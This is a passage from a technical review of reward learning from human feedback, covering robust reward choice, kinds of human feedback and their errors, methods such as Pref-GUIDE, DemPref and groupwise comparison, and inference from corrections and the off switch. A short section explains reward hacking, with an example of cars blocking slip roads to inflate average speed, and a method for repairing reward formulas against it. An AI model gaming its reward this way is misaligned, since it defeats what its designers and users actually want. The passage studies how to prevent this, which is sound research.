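The robot takes the detour, since it can lose at most 0.6 that way. A Bayesian robot might pass the laptop instead. If it assigned a probability of 0.9 to only spills mattering, passing the laptop would have an expected loss of 0.1 and the detour 0.54. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume that the possible rewards are known but their probabilities are not. The drawback is that one far-fetched reward function can determine the decision.

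The framework also limits each reward to between 0 and 1. Skalse and colleagues' result for new environments implies that, without some limit, the worst loss could be arbitrarily large. The guarantee no longer holds if a mistaken answer or a wrong model of the person has removed the true reward from the set.

Calculating the choice can be hard, and no single algorithm covers every problem. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, mainly estimates how much more reward one policy gets than another. It finds the smallest and largest values of this difference across the consistent reward functions and returns their midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them.

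For example, a simulated person named Alice values the objects along a three-lane road. She values always steering right 0.39 more than always steering left. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returns 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. A reward function chosen arbitrarily from those consistent with the feedback could be wrong by up to 1.64.

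The halving follows from choosing the midpoint, so it isn't evidence of how well the method would work with real people. The range is more informative than the estimate because it includes negative numbers, which means the six pieces of feedback don't establish which policy Alice prefers. A method that returned a single reward function would not have shown this. An engineer who sees a possible error of 0.82 knows to ask Alice more questions before relying on the estimate.

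## How well does each kind of evidence work when people are inconsistent and data are few?

Comparisons rule out more reward functions than demonstrations do when data are unlimited and the model of the person is perfect. But a robot's owner will give it a few hundred answers at most, and would answer some questions differently a week later. The value of each kind of evidence therefore depends on what mistakes people make when giving it and how long it takes them.

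Researchers have studied this with both simulated and real people. Simulated people can give thousands of answers but make only the mistakes programmed into them. Studies with real people often have only about ten participants.

### Six kinds of answer from a simulated person

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. Six of the environments involve a simulated body learning to move, one a robot arm and three driving in traffic. The feedback came from a simulated person who knew the true reward and judged segments of up to 50 steps, taken from agents at different stages of training.

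| Kind of feedback | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one segment, based on its return |
| Comparison | The better of two segments, leaving out near-ties |
| Demonstration | A segment produced by a well-trained agent |
| Correction | A better version of a given segment, from the same starting state |
| Description | A score for a cluster of similar single steps |
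| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

Metz and colleagues used five datasets of each kind, each containing 10,000 segments or, for the descriptive kinds, 10,000 clusters. They trained a reward model on each dataset and an agent on each reward model. The reward models for ratings and descriptions predicted the numbers directly. Those for the other four kinds used the Bradley-Terry model and treated each demonstration as preferred to a stretch of random behaviour.

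When the data contained no mistakes, the two descriptive kinds of feedback generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best for swimming. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback did as well as the expert agents. In others, such as swimming, they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

Descriptions work well here, but that is weak evidence that people should be asked for them. Each description is the average true reward of a cluster of nearly identical steps, so ten thousand of them give almost the whole reward function. No person could provide these averages, because each cluster is a list of joint positions, speeds and torques.

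Metz and colleagues simulated mistakes by adding random noise to the true rewards and recomputing the answers. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Those trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation and lost less of it. The noise often harmed the agents less than the reward models, and moderate noise sometimes improved the agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise mostly changed answers about close pairs, so the reward model relied more on the clear ones.

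Every kind of feedback worked less well with fewer answers, but comparisons still did relatively well, while ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. The test may have been unfair to descriptions, because someone who could give only a few would presumably include more in each one.

Combining several kinds of evidence had mixed results. Averaging all six reward models matched the best single kind for a running robot, but did no better than the average single kind for a walking robot. In a smaller trial on the running robot, corrections were the weakest kind, and every pair that excluded them did better than either kind alone.

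With the simulated noise, a better segment still gets a better rating on average. At a noise level of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points but can't take a rating off the scale, so a segment that deserves 10 gets about 6.6 on average and one that deserves 1 gets about 4.4. Enough ratings would therefore recover the right order, but real people's scores can be wrong in a way that more ratings don't fix.

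### The same behaviour, different scores

In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed scores that 50 people had given an agent as it learned three games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide and seek). Each person had watched for five or ten minutes per game, continuously scoring the agent between −1 and 1.

Ji and Chen used an image-recognition network to measure how alike stretches of play were. For one person, they picked eight stretches from each game and, for each one, found the most similar stretch at least 100 time steps away. The matched stretches looked nearly identical, yet the person had given them very different scores. For most of the 50 people, how a stretch looked had no clear relation to the score it got, although the problem was less obvious in bowling.

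Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistency to people's shifting standards. Early on, people reward an agent for trying things, but later they expect it to head for the treasure. Tiredness and lapses of attention also add noise. But each stretch was only three images long, so the person may also have been responding to something outside it. For example, searching a corner makes sense only the first time, but the images look the same the second time. In that case the person was consistent, but the trajectory was too short to show it. The matched stretches don't show how much of the variation comes from each cause.

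Shifting standards are especially harmful when the agent is improving. Suppose each score is the quality of the behaviour plus the person's leniency at the time, and that leniency falls from 0.4 to −0.4.

| | Quality | Score early on | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering about | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Heading for the treasure | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The agent does 80% of its wandering early and 80% of its heading for the treasure later, so the average score is 0.24 for wandering and 0.06 for heading for the treasure. A reward model fitted directly to the scores will rank wandering higher, and collecting more scores in the same way will only increase the model's confidence in that ranking.

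### Turning scores into comparisons

In either column of that table, heading for the treasure scores 0.3 more than wandering. *Pref-GUIDE* relies on such differences. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and forms all 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch of behaviour with the higher score counts as better, unless the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale (0.1 here), in which case the pair is a tie. A reward model then learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model. Leniency changes little in five seconds, so it cancels out when two scores are compared.

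The method can't correct for a change in the person's preferences. If they at first preferred exploring to collecting the nearest treasure and later preferred the reverse, the early and late pairs would contradict each other. The 45 pairs also contain no more information than the ten scores they came from.

After people stopped scoring, the agents kept training on the learned rewards, for 15 minutes in bowling and 50 minutes in the other games. Ji and Chen compared their method with GUIDE, an earlier method that fits the scores directly. With scores from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, their method did better than GUIDE in all three games. Removing either the five-second window or the ties made these results worse. With scores from all 50 people, their method did slightly worse than GUIDE in the treasure game.

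A second version trains one reward model per person and has all 50 models vote on every pair. The share of the votes becomes the label, so a narrow majority counts as a weak preference. This version did best with both groups of people, and in the two harder games it outperformed an expert-designed reward. The models of the 15 people with the lowest test scores voted with the majority about as often as those of the top 15, so the vote didn't work by excluding the low scorers. Voting assumes that people want the same thing, which is reasonable when everyone is watching the same game. A robot with one owner would gain less from other people's votes if the owner's tastes were unusual.

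Nobody in this study compared two stretches of play. The results support using only the order of live scores over short periods, but they don't show that people would have been more consistent if the researchers had asked for comparisons. Subtracting each person's recent average from their scores might also have worked, but the study didn't include this as a baseline.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also keep only the order, but they start from deliberate ratings of whole trajectories, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Their method, R4, draws one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and adjusts the reward to reduce

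loss = the average, over the classes, of (predicted rank − rating)²

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but predicted ranks of 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.67. One argument for ratings is that a person can call two trajectories bad, whereas a comparison shows only which is worse. R4 uses part of this information, because it learns to rank both below the neutral ones.

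R4 can change its rating classes as people's standards change. People can use several grades of "bad" while the agent performs poorly, and the program later merges these grades into one. Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss excludes exactly the reward functions that contradict the ratings, but the proof assumes that people sort trajectories without error. In their user study, R4 did better than an earlier rating method, although ratings varied substantially between participants.

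### How steady are comparisons?

There is some direct evidence that people agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, each annotator's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored items one at a time. Annotators also used the five-point scale very differently, with average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 and the share of items given a 1 or a 5 ranging from 10% to 81%. The gain in agreement is modest, and the results may be different for judgements of movements.

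People's comparisons are not stable over time either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of language-model answers after three days and preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. With only 75 comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. If all the pairs were equally hard and people answered independently each time, 68% agreement would mean that they gave their usual answer 80% of the time. SARA began to beat the Bradley-Terry baseline on most of its datasets at the corresponding error rate of 20%.

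People find it harder to compare similar trajectories. In *DAPPER* (2025), they called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable. When they did state a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of similarity, and always right once the behaviours were different enough. This is a problem for a machine that chooses its own questions, because the most informative pairs are often similar. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that people struggled with such pairs and let them skip the difficult ones. An "about equal" button can have a similar effect, and it reduced wrong answers from simulated users in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020).

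### Comparing groups instead of pairs

If similar behaviours deserve similar rewards, a person can judge many of them at once. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for doing this. A circular chart shows all the agent's recent behaviours, and the software joins similar ones into larger and larger clusters. It measures similarity by *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or compresses the timing of one movement to line it up with another, so a fast hop and a slow hop count as nearly the same. The user picks two groups, watches the videos, moves any that don't belong, and says which group is closer to the behaviour they want.

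Comparing a group of eight behaviours with a group of five could produce 40 pairs for the reward model. The program uses only eight pairs, enough for every behaviour to appear at least once, because agents trained on all the pairs often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work tried both this interface and ordinary pairs, spending 21 minutes giving feedback with each. They taught a one-legged robot to hop, and were told to prefer movement to the right and use height as a tiebreaker. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% of the preferences from groups were wrong, compared with 12.8% from pairs. The resulting robots earned an average true reward of 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with ten participants this difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants rated the new interface as more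 efficient but harder to use, and some found it more mentally demanding.

The 86.7% figure counts pairs in the training data, and one judgement about two groups of eight creates eight pairs, so participants may have made fewer judgements than before. A wrong judgement about two groups also mislabels most of the pairs drawn from them, so mistakes occur in batches.

Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% improvement in the trained agents' rewards, but with simulated users in six environments. The simulated user chose which groups to compare using their true average returns, which a real user has to judge from the videos. When the researchers limited group and pairwise comparisons to the same number of preferences, the advantage of groups was smaller and no longer significant (p = 0.078). When the software also chose the groups, the agents did worse than with pairs. Clustering by similarity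 therefore seems to help because it produces more preferences and lets people find useful comparisons, not because groups are better evidence in themselves.

The clusters are also only as good as the distance measure. If the software grouped walks across the room by position, it might put a walk that nearly touches the laptop in the same cluster as several that stay a little further away, and the user would have to notice and remove it.

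### Adding reasons

Suppose someone prefers a walk that is both shorter and further from the laptop than the alternative. The comparison doesn't show which difference mattered, but a stated reason would. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected 350 human comparisons of a simulated vehicle driving round obstacles to a goal. With each comparison, the person also ticked reasons such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness".

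Their neural network predicts both the preference and the reasons, and training reduces

loss = preference loss + 0.2 × reason loss + 0.001 × penalty

The penalty discourages rewards that are very large or that change sharply from one step to the next. The vehicle then trained on the task's own reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision, and how often three annotators preferred its driving when they didn't know which version they were watching.

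| Training of the reward model | Success (0.1) | Preferred (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 33.1% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| With reasons | 73.3% | 65.4% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| With the penalty | 75.0% | 68.3% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 67.2% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to comparisons helped a great deal, but adding the penalty instead helped at least as much and requires no human effort. With the penalty in place, adding reasons made almost no difference to the annotators' preferences, and it raised the success rate in one setting but lowered it in the other. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty alone is a strong alternative.

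The way the network uses the reasons may limit their value. The reason loss trains it to recognise when a clip deserves the label "safe clearance", which encourages it to represent clearance internally but does not require the learned reward to rise with clearance. A reason therefore works much like a similarity judgement. It helps to identify the relevant features, but the comparisons still have to determine whether each feature raises or lowers the reward. A method that treated the reason as a statement about the weight on clearance could learn more from each reason a person ticks.

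The earlier *Tell me why* (2024) used more detailed feedback, with labels for the parts of each trajectory that were better or worse. This sped up learning, but the labeller was simulated. According to the paper, such labels take more mental effort than a plain comparison, and whether they are worth it depends on the task and the person.

### What an answer costs

Demonstrations usually take the most effort. According to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), demonstrations and descriptions both take more thought than simpler kinds of feedback. Guiding a robot by hand also takes physical effort, which people in the *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) user study rated at 31.7 on average, compared with 3.8 for answering preference questions. Overall workload was also lower for the questions.

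The evidence conflicts on whether ratings or comparisons are easier for people to give. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier in some domains, while Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people found ratings less effort. Rating means watching one trajectory instead of two, but also keeping a standard in mind. Which is easier probably depends on how long the trajectories are and how familiar the task is.

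At four seconds per answer, about the pace in Christiano and colleagues' study, a person makes 15 comparisons a minute. If 12.8% of the answers are wrong, as they were for pairs in the hopping study, each one carries at most 0.45 bits of information instead of 1, so a minute of comparisons provides at most about 7 bits. A demonstration that perfectly picks out one of 1,000 equally likely routes provides about 10 bits. By this rough calculation, a demonstration provides more information per minute only if it takes less than about a minute and a half. Walking across a room with a mug easily takes less time than that, but guiding a seven-jointed arm through several attempts may take longer.

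Both figures are upper limits, because demonstrators also make mistakes and a comparison provides the full 0.45 bits only when the machine assigns both answers equal probability. As the machine learns, the pairs that still meet this condition will often be closely matched, and people make more mistakes on those, so later comparisons will tend to provide less information than earlier ones.

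## How can different kinds of evidence be combined?

Demonstrations tend to be most useful at the start and comparisons later, so a robot that can learn from both should need less of its owner's time. People also reveal what they want in other ways, such as by pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. The robot can combine all this evidence using Bayes' rule if it can calculate how probable each act would be under each candidate reward function. Reward functions score trajectories rather than acts like pushes, so the robot also needs a way to relate these acts to trajectories.

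### Every act as a choice

Jeon and colleagues deal with this through *reward-rational implicit choice*. They treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options. A *grounding function* then maps each option to the trajectory it leads to, or to a probability distribution over trajectories. The Boltzmann rule gives

P(act) = exp(β × R(trajectory the act leads to)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × R(trajectory the option leads to)) over every option the person had

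Suppose a robot is carrying the mug across the room with the laptop. The table shows the results of applying the formula to four things the robot's owner might do.

| What the owner does | The options | Where each option leads |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a route by guiding the robot | Every trajectory the owner could have guided it along | That trajectory |
| Compares two recordings | The two recordings | The recorded trajectory |
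| Corrects the robot by pushing its arm away from the laptop | Every push the owner could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or completing the planned trajectory |

Grounding a correction involves guessing what the owner meant. A push changes the arm's position at one moment, but the owner presumably didn't want a sudden swerve, so Jeon and colleagues spread the change over the neighbouring positions and keep the start and end of the trajectory fixed.

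With this formula, a robot can learn a lot from whether its owner uses the off switch. Suppose that stopping halfway has a reward of 0, and that carrying on past the laptop has a reward of −2 for an owner who worries about the laptop and 2 for one who doesn't. With β = 1, the worried owner switches the robot off with probability 0.88, and the other does so with probability 0.12. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, being switched off raises the probability of "worried" to 0.88. If the owner is watching and does nothing, that probability falls to 0.12.

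Praise and criticism also fit the formula. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. They therefore treat praise as a choice of the robot's trajectory over the one the person expected, and criticism as the reverse. This would explain why people's scores for the same behaviour fall as an agent improves. A clean carpet can also be evidence of what people want, because it suggests that they have been taking care to walk round it.

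### The mug with two sources

If each act depends only on the person's reward function, the robot can multiply the probabilities:

P(all the evidence, if R is right) = the product, over the acts, of P(act, if R is right)

Each act has its own choice set, grounding and rationality coefficient.

The three kinds of person in the earlier example prefer the left by a reward of ln 3, are indifferent, or prefer the right by ln 3. The machine sees someone walk round the right of the table. With LESS's correction for the similar routes on that side, it assigns the three kinds probabilities of 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50, respectively. It then plays the person one recording from each side and asks which is better, and the person answers "right".

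| | Prefers left | Indifferent | Prefers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the walk | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Chance of answering "right" | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Belief after the answer | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

If the person had answered "left", the beliefs would have become 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. The answer would have conflicted with the walk, so "indifferent" would have been the best explanation.

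The machine would reach the same beliefs if the answer came before the walk. An error in the model of either act carries over into the combined result. With a reward-only choice model and thirty routes on the right, the walk and the answer together give "prefers right" a probability of 0.51. The answer alone would have given it 0.50, so the machine has learned almost nothing from the walk, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell.

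### Demonstrations first, then questions

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref. The owner first gives one or more demonstrations, which determine the robot's starting belief about the weights on a known set of features. The robot then chooses pairs of trajectories, asks the owner which is better, and updates its belief after each answer.

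*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, a longer paper on the same method, proves that collecting the demonstration before asking questions is at least as good as the reverse. The total information from a demonstration and an answer is the information in the demonstration plus whatever the answer adds. A robot that has already seen the demonstration can use it to pick the question that will add the most, while a robot that asks first has to pick without it.

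The argument is sound for a single question but less secure for a series, because the robot picks each question for its immediate value and doesn't plan ahead. According to the paper, this approach has no guarantee when the robot maximises information. In the paper's simulations, giving one demonstration before 15 questions worked slightly but consistently better than giving it afterwards. Leaving out the demonstration made a much bigger difference, especially when the robot had asked only a few questions.

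Jeon and colleagues found a similar order without imposing it. They let a simulated robot decide at each step whether to request a demonstration or a comparison, choosing whichever would rule out more reward functions. Asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later worked best. The robot learned a more accurate reward than it did from demonstrations alone, and needed fewer requests than with comparisons alone. But the simulated people never made mistakes, and the study assumed that a demonstration took no more effort than a comparison.

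There is a flaw in how DemPref learns from demonstrations. Both papers give the starting belief as

starting belief in w ∝ exp(β × w · total features of the demonstrations) × prior belief in w

This leaves out the sum over the choice set, which is harmless only if the sum is about the same for all candidate weights. In the first mug example, a careful person gave the right-hand route a reward of −2 and a hurried person gave it −4. Under the full Boltzmann rule, a walk to the right favours "hurried" by 2.7 to 1. Without the sum, the same walk favours "careful" by 7.4 to 1, because a careful person gives every walk a higher reward. Most of the simulations used a β of only 0.02 for demonstrations. A low β reduces this error, but it also reduces how much the robot learns from the demonstration.

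### Which question should the robot ask?

Earlier methods, and the first version of DemPref, chose questions by *volume removal*. After each answer, the robot multiplies its belief in each candidate by the probability of that answer if that candidate were correct. The beliefs then add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot rescales the beliefs to add up to 1 again, then asks the question with the highest expected shortfall.

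After the walk to the right, the machine assigns probability 0.58 to the answer "right" to the left-right question. That answer would remove 0.42 of the volume and "left" would remove 0.58, so the expected removal is 0.49. If the machine instead shows the person two identical right-hand routes, each answer has probability 0.5 whatever the person prefers, so either one removes 0.50 of the volume. This is the highest possible score for a question with two options. But the answer removes the same share from every candidate, so rescaling restores the machine's previous beliefs exactly.

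*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* proves that, for any number of options, a question in which all the trajectories are identical maximises volume removal. In practice, the robot may show people pairs that are almost identical, or pairs that differ but are equally good. The paper describes a car whose only information is that its owner wants to merge at a speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. The car could try to halve the range by asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better, but few people could tell the difference.

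The alternative is to maximise *information gain*:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward

Here uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. For the left-right question, the uncertainty about the answer is 0.98 bits. Knowing that the person prefers one side would still leave 0.81 bits, because their answer is partly random, and knowing that they are indifferent would leave 1 bit. The average of these, weighted by the machine's beliefs, is 0.87 bits, so the question is worth about 0.98 − 0.87 = 0.11 bits. For two identical routes, the uncertainty is 1 bit with or without knowing the person's preferences, so the question is worth nothing.

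Information gain therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. It avoids comparisons between nearly identical trajectories without a separate measure of similarity, because trajectories with similar features have similar rewards under every candidate reward function. This depends on the robot having the right features. If they include an irrelevant one, such as the angle of the elbow, the robot may still ask about two trajectories that look the same to the person.

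### When should it stop asking?

Each question also takes some of the person's time. If the robot subtracts a penalty for this time from the information gain, the best policy is to stop asking as soon as the result is not positive for any question.

Suppose the machine asks a question only when the expected information gain exceeds 0.10 bits, and the left-right question is the only one available. After the walk, the expected gain is 0.11 bits, so the machine asks. If the person answers "right", the expected gain from asking again is 0.08 bits, so the machine stops. If the person answers "left", which conflicts with the walk, the expected gain from asking again is 0.11 bits, so the machine asks once more.

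The rule works because answers make later questions less valuable on average, although a surprising answer can make the next question more valuable. Here the average value of a second question is 0.09 bits. Somebody still has to decide how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth, because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

### How well DemPref worked

Palan and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a car, a lunar lander and a robot arm. With one demonstration and ten questions, the robot's estimate of the weights was as accurate as it was without a demonstration after 30 questions for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. However, Palan and colleagues describe the runs as 25 questions long, so it is unclear how they obtained the figures of 30 and 35.

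More demonstrations didn't always help. Three worked better than one for the lander and, at first, for the car, but worse for the arm. Palan and colleagues attribute the arm result to poor demonstrations, which made the robot more confident in weights that were further from the true ones.

They then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. When asked to choose, people said the DemPref robot did the task better and that they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). Robots trained on demonstrations alone often gave too much weight to avoiding the block. When the block was closer to the robot than in training, some didn't try to reach the goal.

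People didn't find DemPref significantly easier to use, partly because it took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison question. The study shows that comparisons can make up for clumsy demonstrations, but it had no group that used comparisons alone, so it doesn't show that the demonstration added anything.

DemPref still chose questions by volume removal in that study. Later tests compared volume removal with information gain, and the robot learned faster with information gain in all four simulated environments. In user studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot arm, participants found the information-gain questions easier (p < 0.005). In the simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart and preferred the behaviour the robot had learned. With an added "about equal" button, identical trajectories were no longer the best choice under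 volume removal, but information gain still performed better.

### Demonstrations that show where to look

Demonstrations can help train an agent even when they aren't used as evidence about the reward. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons to train agents on nine Atari games, without letting the agents see the score. An agent first learned to imitate an expert. Annotators then compared clips of its play, each under two seconds long. In the basic version, a neural network learned a reward only from their answers, not from the demonstrations.

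Demonstrations helped mainly by bringing the agent to parts of the game that were worth comparing. In *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, where points are hard to find, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Ibarz and colleagues argue that random exploration produces clips too similar for comparisons to convey much. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Combining demonstrations with about 1,000 comparisons was enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine.

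Another version also used the demonstrations as evidence, by pairing clips of the agent's earliest play with clips from the expert and automatically labelling the expert's as better. With the full budget of 6,800 comparisons, it added 1,000 of these automatic comparisons to the first 500 and none to the rest. This helped in the games where points are hard to find, but it hurt in *Breakout* because the expert hadn't used the best strategy of tunnelling behind the wall of bricks.

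Most of the annotators were programs that knew the true score. People's answers worked about as well in most games, but clearly worse in three. Some of these people tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent headed in a promising direction, but the agent ended up repeating fruitless movements.

Chatbot developers usually follow the same order, training a model to imitate example answers before training it on comparisons. There too, the examples often affect the reward model only indirectly, by changing which answers people compare.

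### Comparing a walk with slight variations of it

A robot can also turn demonstrations and corrections into comparisons. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, deform each trajectory a person provides and train a neural network to give the original a higher reward than the deformed versions. The network also learns from people's rankings of the robot's own trajectories. Nobody has to specify the features in advance, and people can give different kinds of feedback in any order. Mehta and Losey report that their method learned tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly when the tasks were unexpected, and that participants in a user study preferred it.

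This approach avoids the sum over every possible trajectory, but it limits what can be learned from a demonstration. If a person carries the mug round the left of the table, small deformations of that path also go left. Comparing the path with them may show that the person wanted to keep well away from the laptop, but not that the person preferred the left to the right.

The assumption that the original is better is also weakest for the closest variations. For example, the careful person's walk on the left has 2 metres of clearance and is 5 metres long, which gives it a reward of −1. A variation that is 20 centimetres closer to the laptop and 20 centimetres shorter has a reward of −1.2, so under the Boltzmann rule the person would choose the original only 55% of the time. A machine that treats the original as clearly better overstates the evidence. If it generates fifty such variations, all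 fifty comparisons still come from a single walk.

### Repairing a designer's formula

A designer's reward formula is another source of evidence. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice among the formulas the designer could have written, and interpret each formula through the behaviour it produces in the training environment. The formula is then evidence about what the designer wants in the situations they considered, but much weaker evidence about what they want in others.

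They illustrate this with a robot arm that has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a table and from a person. They started with 1,371 possible sets of weights and ruled out those that didn't fit a formula that worked in two training environments. Many of the remaining sets produced bad behaviour in two new environments. After they added one improved trajectory and one comparison, every remaining set produced the right behaviour in all four environments. The answers contained no errors, so the example shows how the sources can complement each other, but not how often they would in practice.

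Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the designer's formula and learn a correction to it:

repaired reward = designer's reward + learned correction

*Reward hacking* is when an agent scores well on a formula by doing something its designer didn't want. For example, if a formula rewards cars for a high average speed, they may block the slip roads so that nobody else can join the motorway. To find such errors, the method trains an agent on the current reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as one already in use. It then adjusts the correction to reduce

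loss = preference loss + λ₁ × (average squared correction to both trajectories, in pairs the formula ranked correctly) + λ₂ × (average squared correction to the preferred trajectory, in pairs it ranked wrongly)

Suppose the designer of the mug-carrying robot thought only about the length of the walk, so the left route has a reward of −5 and the right route −4. The owner prefers the left. To put the left ahead by 1, the machine could raise the left route's reward by 2 or lower the right route's by 2. Raising the left would add 4λ₂ to the loss, while lowering the right would add nothing. The method therefore tends to penalise the behaviour people dislike rather than add a bonus for the alternative.

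This is sensible if designers usually err by rewarding something too generously, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue is true of most known cases of reward hacking. The penalty on correcting well-ranked pairs is less well justified, because a formula can rank two trajectories correctly and still get the size of the difference wrong, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. The method reduces both penalties over time, so the comparisons can eventually override these assumptions.

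Comparing a policy with the reference policy may also miss a good behaviour that the formula wrongly penalises, because neither policy may ever show it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore describe a variant that can compare other policies when necessary. On a set of tasks known to provoke reward hacking, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons. But the preferences came from a simulated chooser that followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the method assumes people do.

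### Where similarity enters a joint model

A model that combines several kinds of evidence doesn't need the same correction for similarity in each. LESS and the Boltzmann rule give the same answer for a comparison between two trajectories or a choice between "off" and "do nothing". They differ for demonstrations and corrections, because a person could have taken many nearly identical routes or given many nearly identical pushes. To use LESS with DemPref, an engineer would first have to restore the sum over the choice set that DemPref leaves out.

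The reward-only model and LESS also differ when the robot asks about three trajectories at once. Palan and colleagues tested a version of DemPref in which the robot shows the owner's demonstration with two new trajectories and asks the owner to rank all three. The top-ranked trajectory then replaces the demonstration in the next question. If all three are equally good but the two new ones are nearly identical to each other, the reward-only model gives the demonstration a one in three chance of being ranked first, while LESS gives it a one in two chance. A robot that uses the wrong model will misjudge how strongly the owner prefers the demonstration.

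Similarity judgements can enter the model as well, but they are evidence about the features and not about which direction the person prefers. A joint model would need to hold beliefs about both:

belief in (features, w) ∝ prior × P(similarity judgements, given the features) × P(demonstrations and comparisons, given the features and w)

SIRL combines different kinds of evidence in stages, learning an embedding first and a reward afterwards. A model that learned both together could also revise the embedding if it failed to explain the person's preferences.

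### When people choose how to respond

An owner who sees the robot heading for the laptop may be able to push its arm or switch the robot off, and the choice is evidence about the owner's goals. Switching the robot off suggests that no push would have been good enough. A robot can't infer this if it assumes the owner's only options are "off" and "do nothing".

Combining the evidence by putting every act on one list brings back the duplicates problem. If the owner could give the robot any of 1,000 slightly different pushes, each exactly as good as switching it off, the Boltzmann rule gives the off switch a probability of 1 in 1,001. A robot using that model would treat being switched off as much stronger evidence against pushes than it really is.

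Jeon and colleagues instead use two stages. The person first picks a kind of feedback and then a particular act:

P(kind of feedback) ∝ exp(β₀ × the average reward of the trajectories the person would produce with it)

Here β₀ measures how well people choose between kinds of feedback. The formula uses an average, so the number of possible pushes makes no difference, and the off switch gets a probability of one half. Grouping options is natural here because pressing a button and giving a push are clearly different acts.

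In a simulated grid with lava, the two-stage model learned more than a model that ignored which kind of feedback the person chose. When every available correction would have taken the robot through lava, switching it off made it more confident that lava was bad. When the person corrected the robot instead of switching it off, it learned that reaching the goal was important. But when the simulated person chose at random between correcting the robot and switching it off, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did considerably worse. Jeon and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

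### Counting the same evidence twice

The product rule assumes that a person's acts are independent given their reward function. This assumption is doubtful when the acts concern similar trajectories.

If the person answers "right" to the left-right question because they have just walked that way and want to seem consistent, the answer adds no evidence beyond the walk. The belief in "prefers right" should then stay at 0.50 instead of rising to 0.64.

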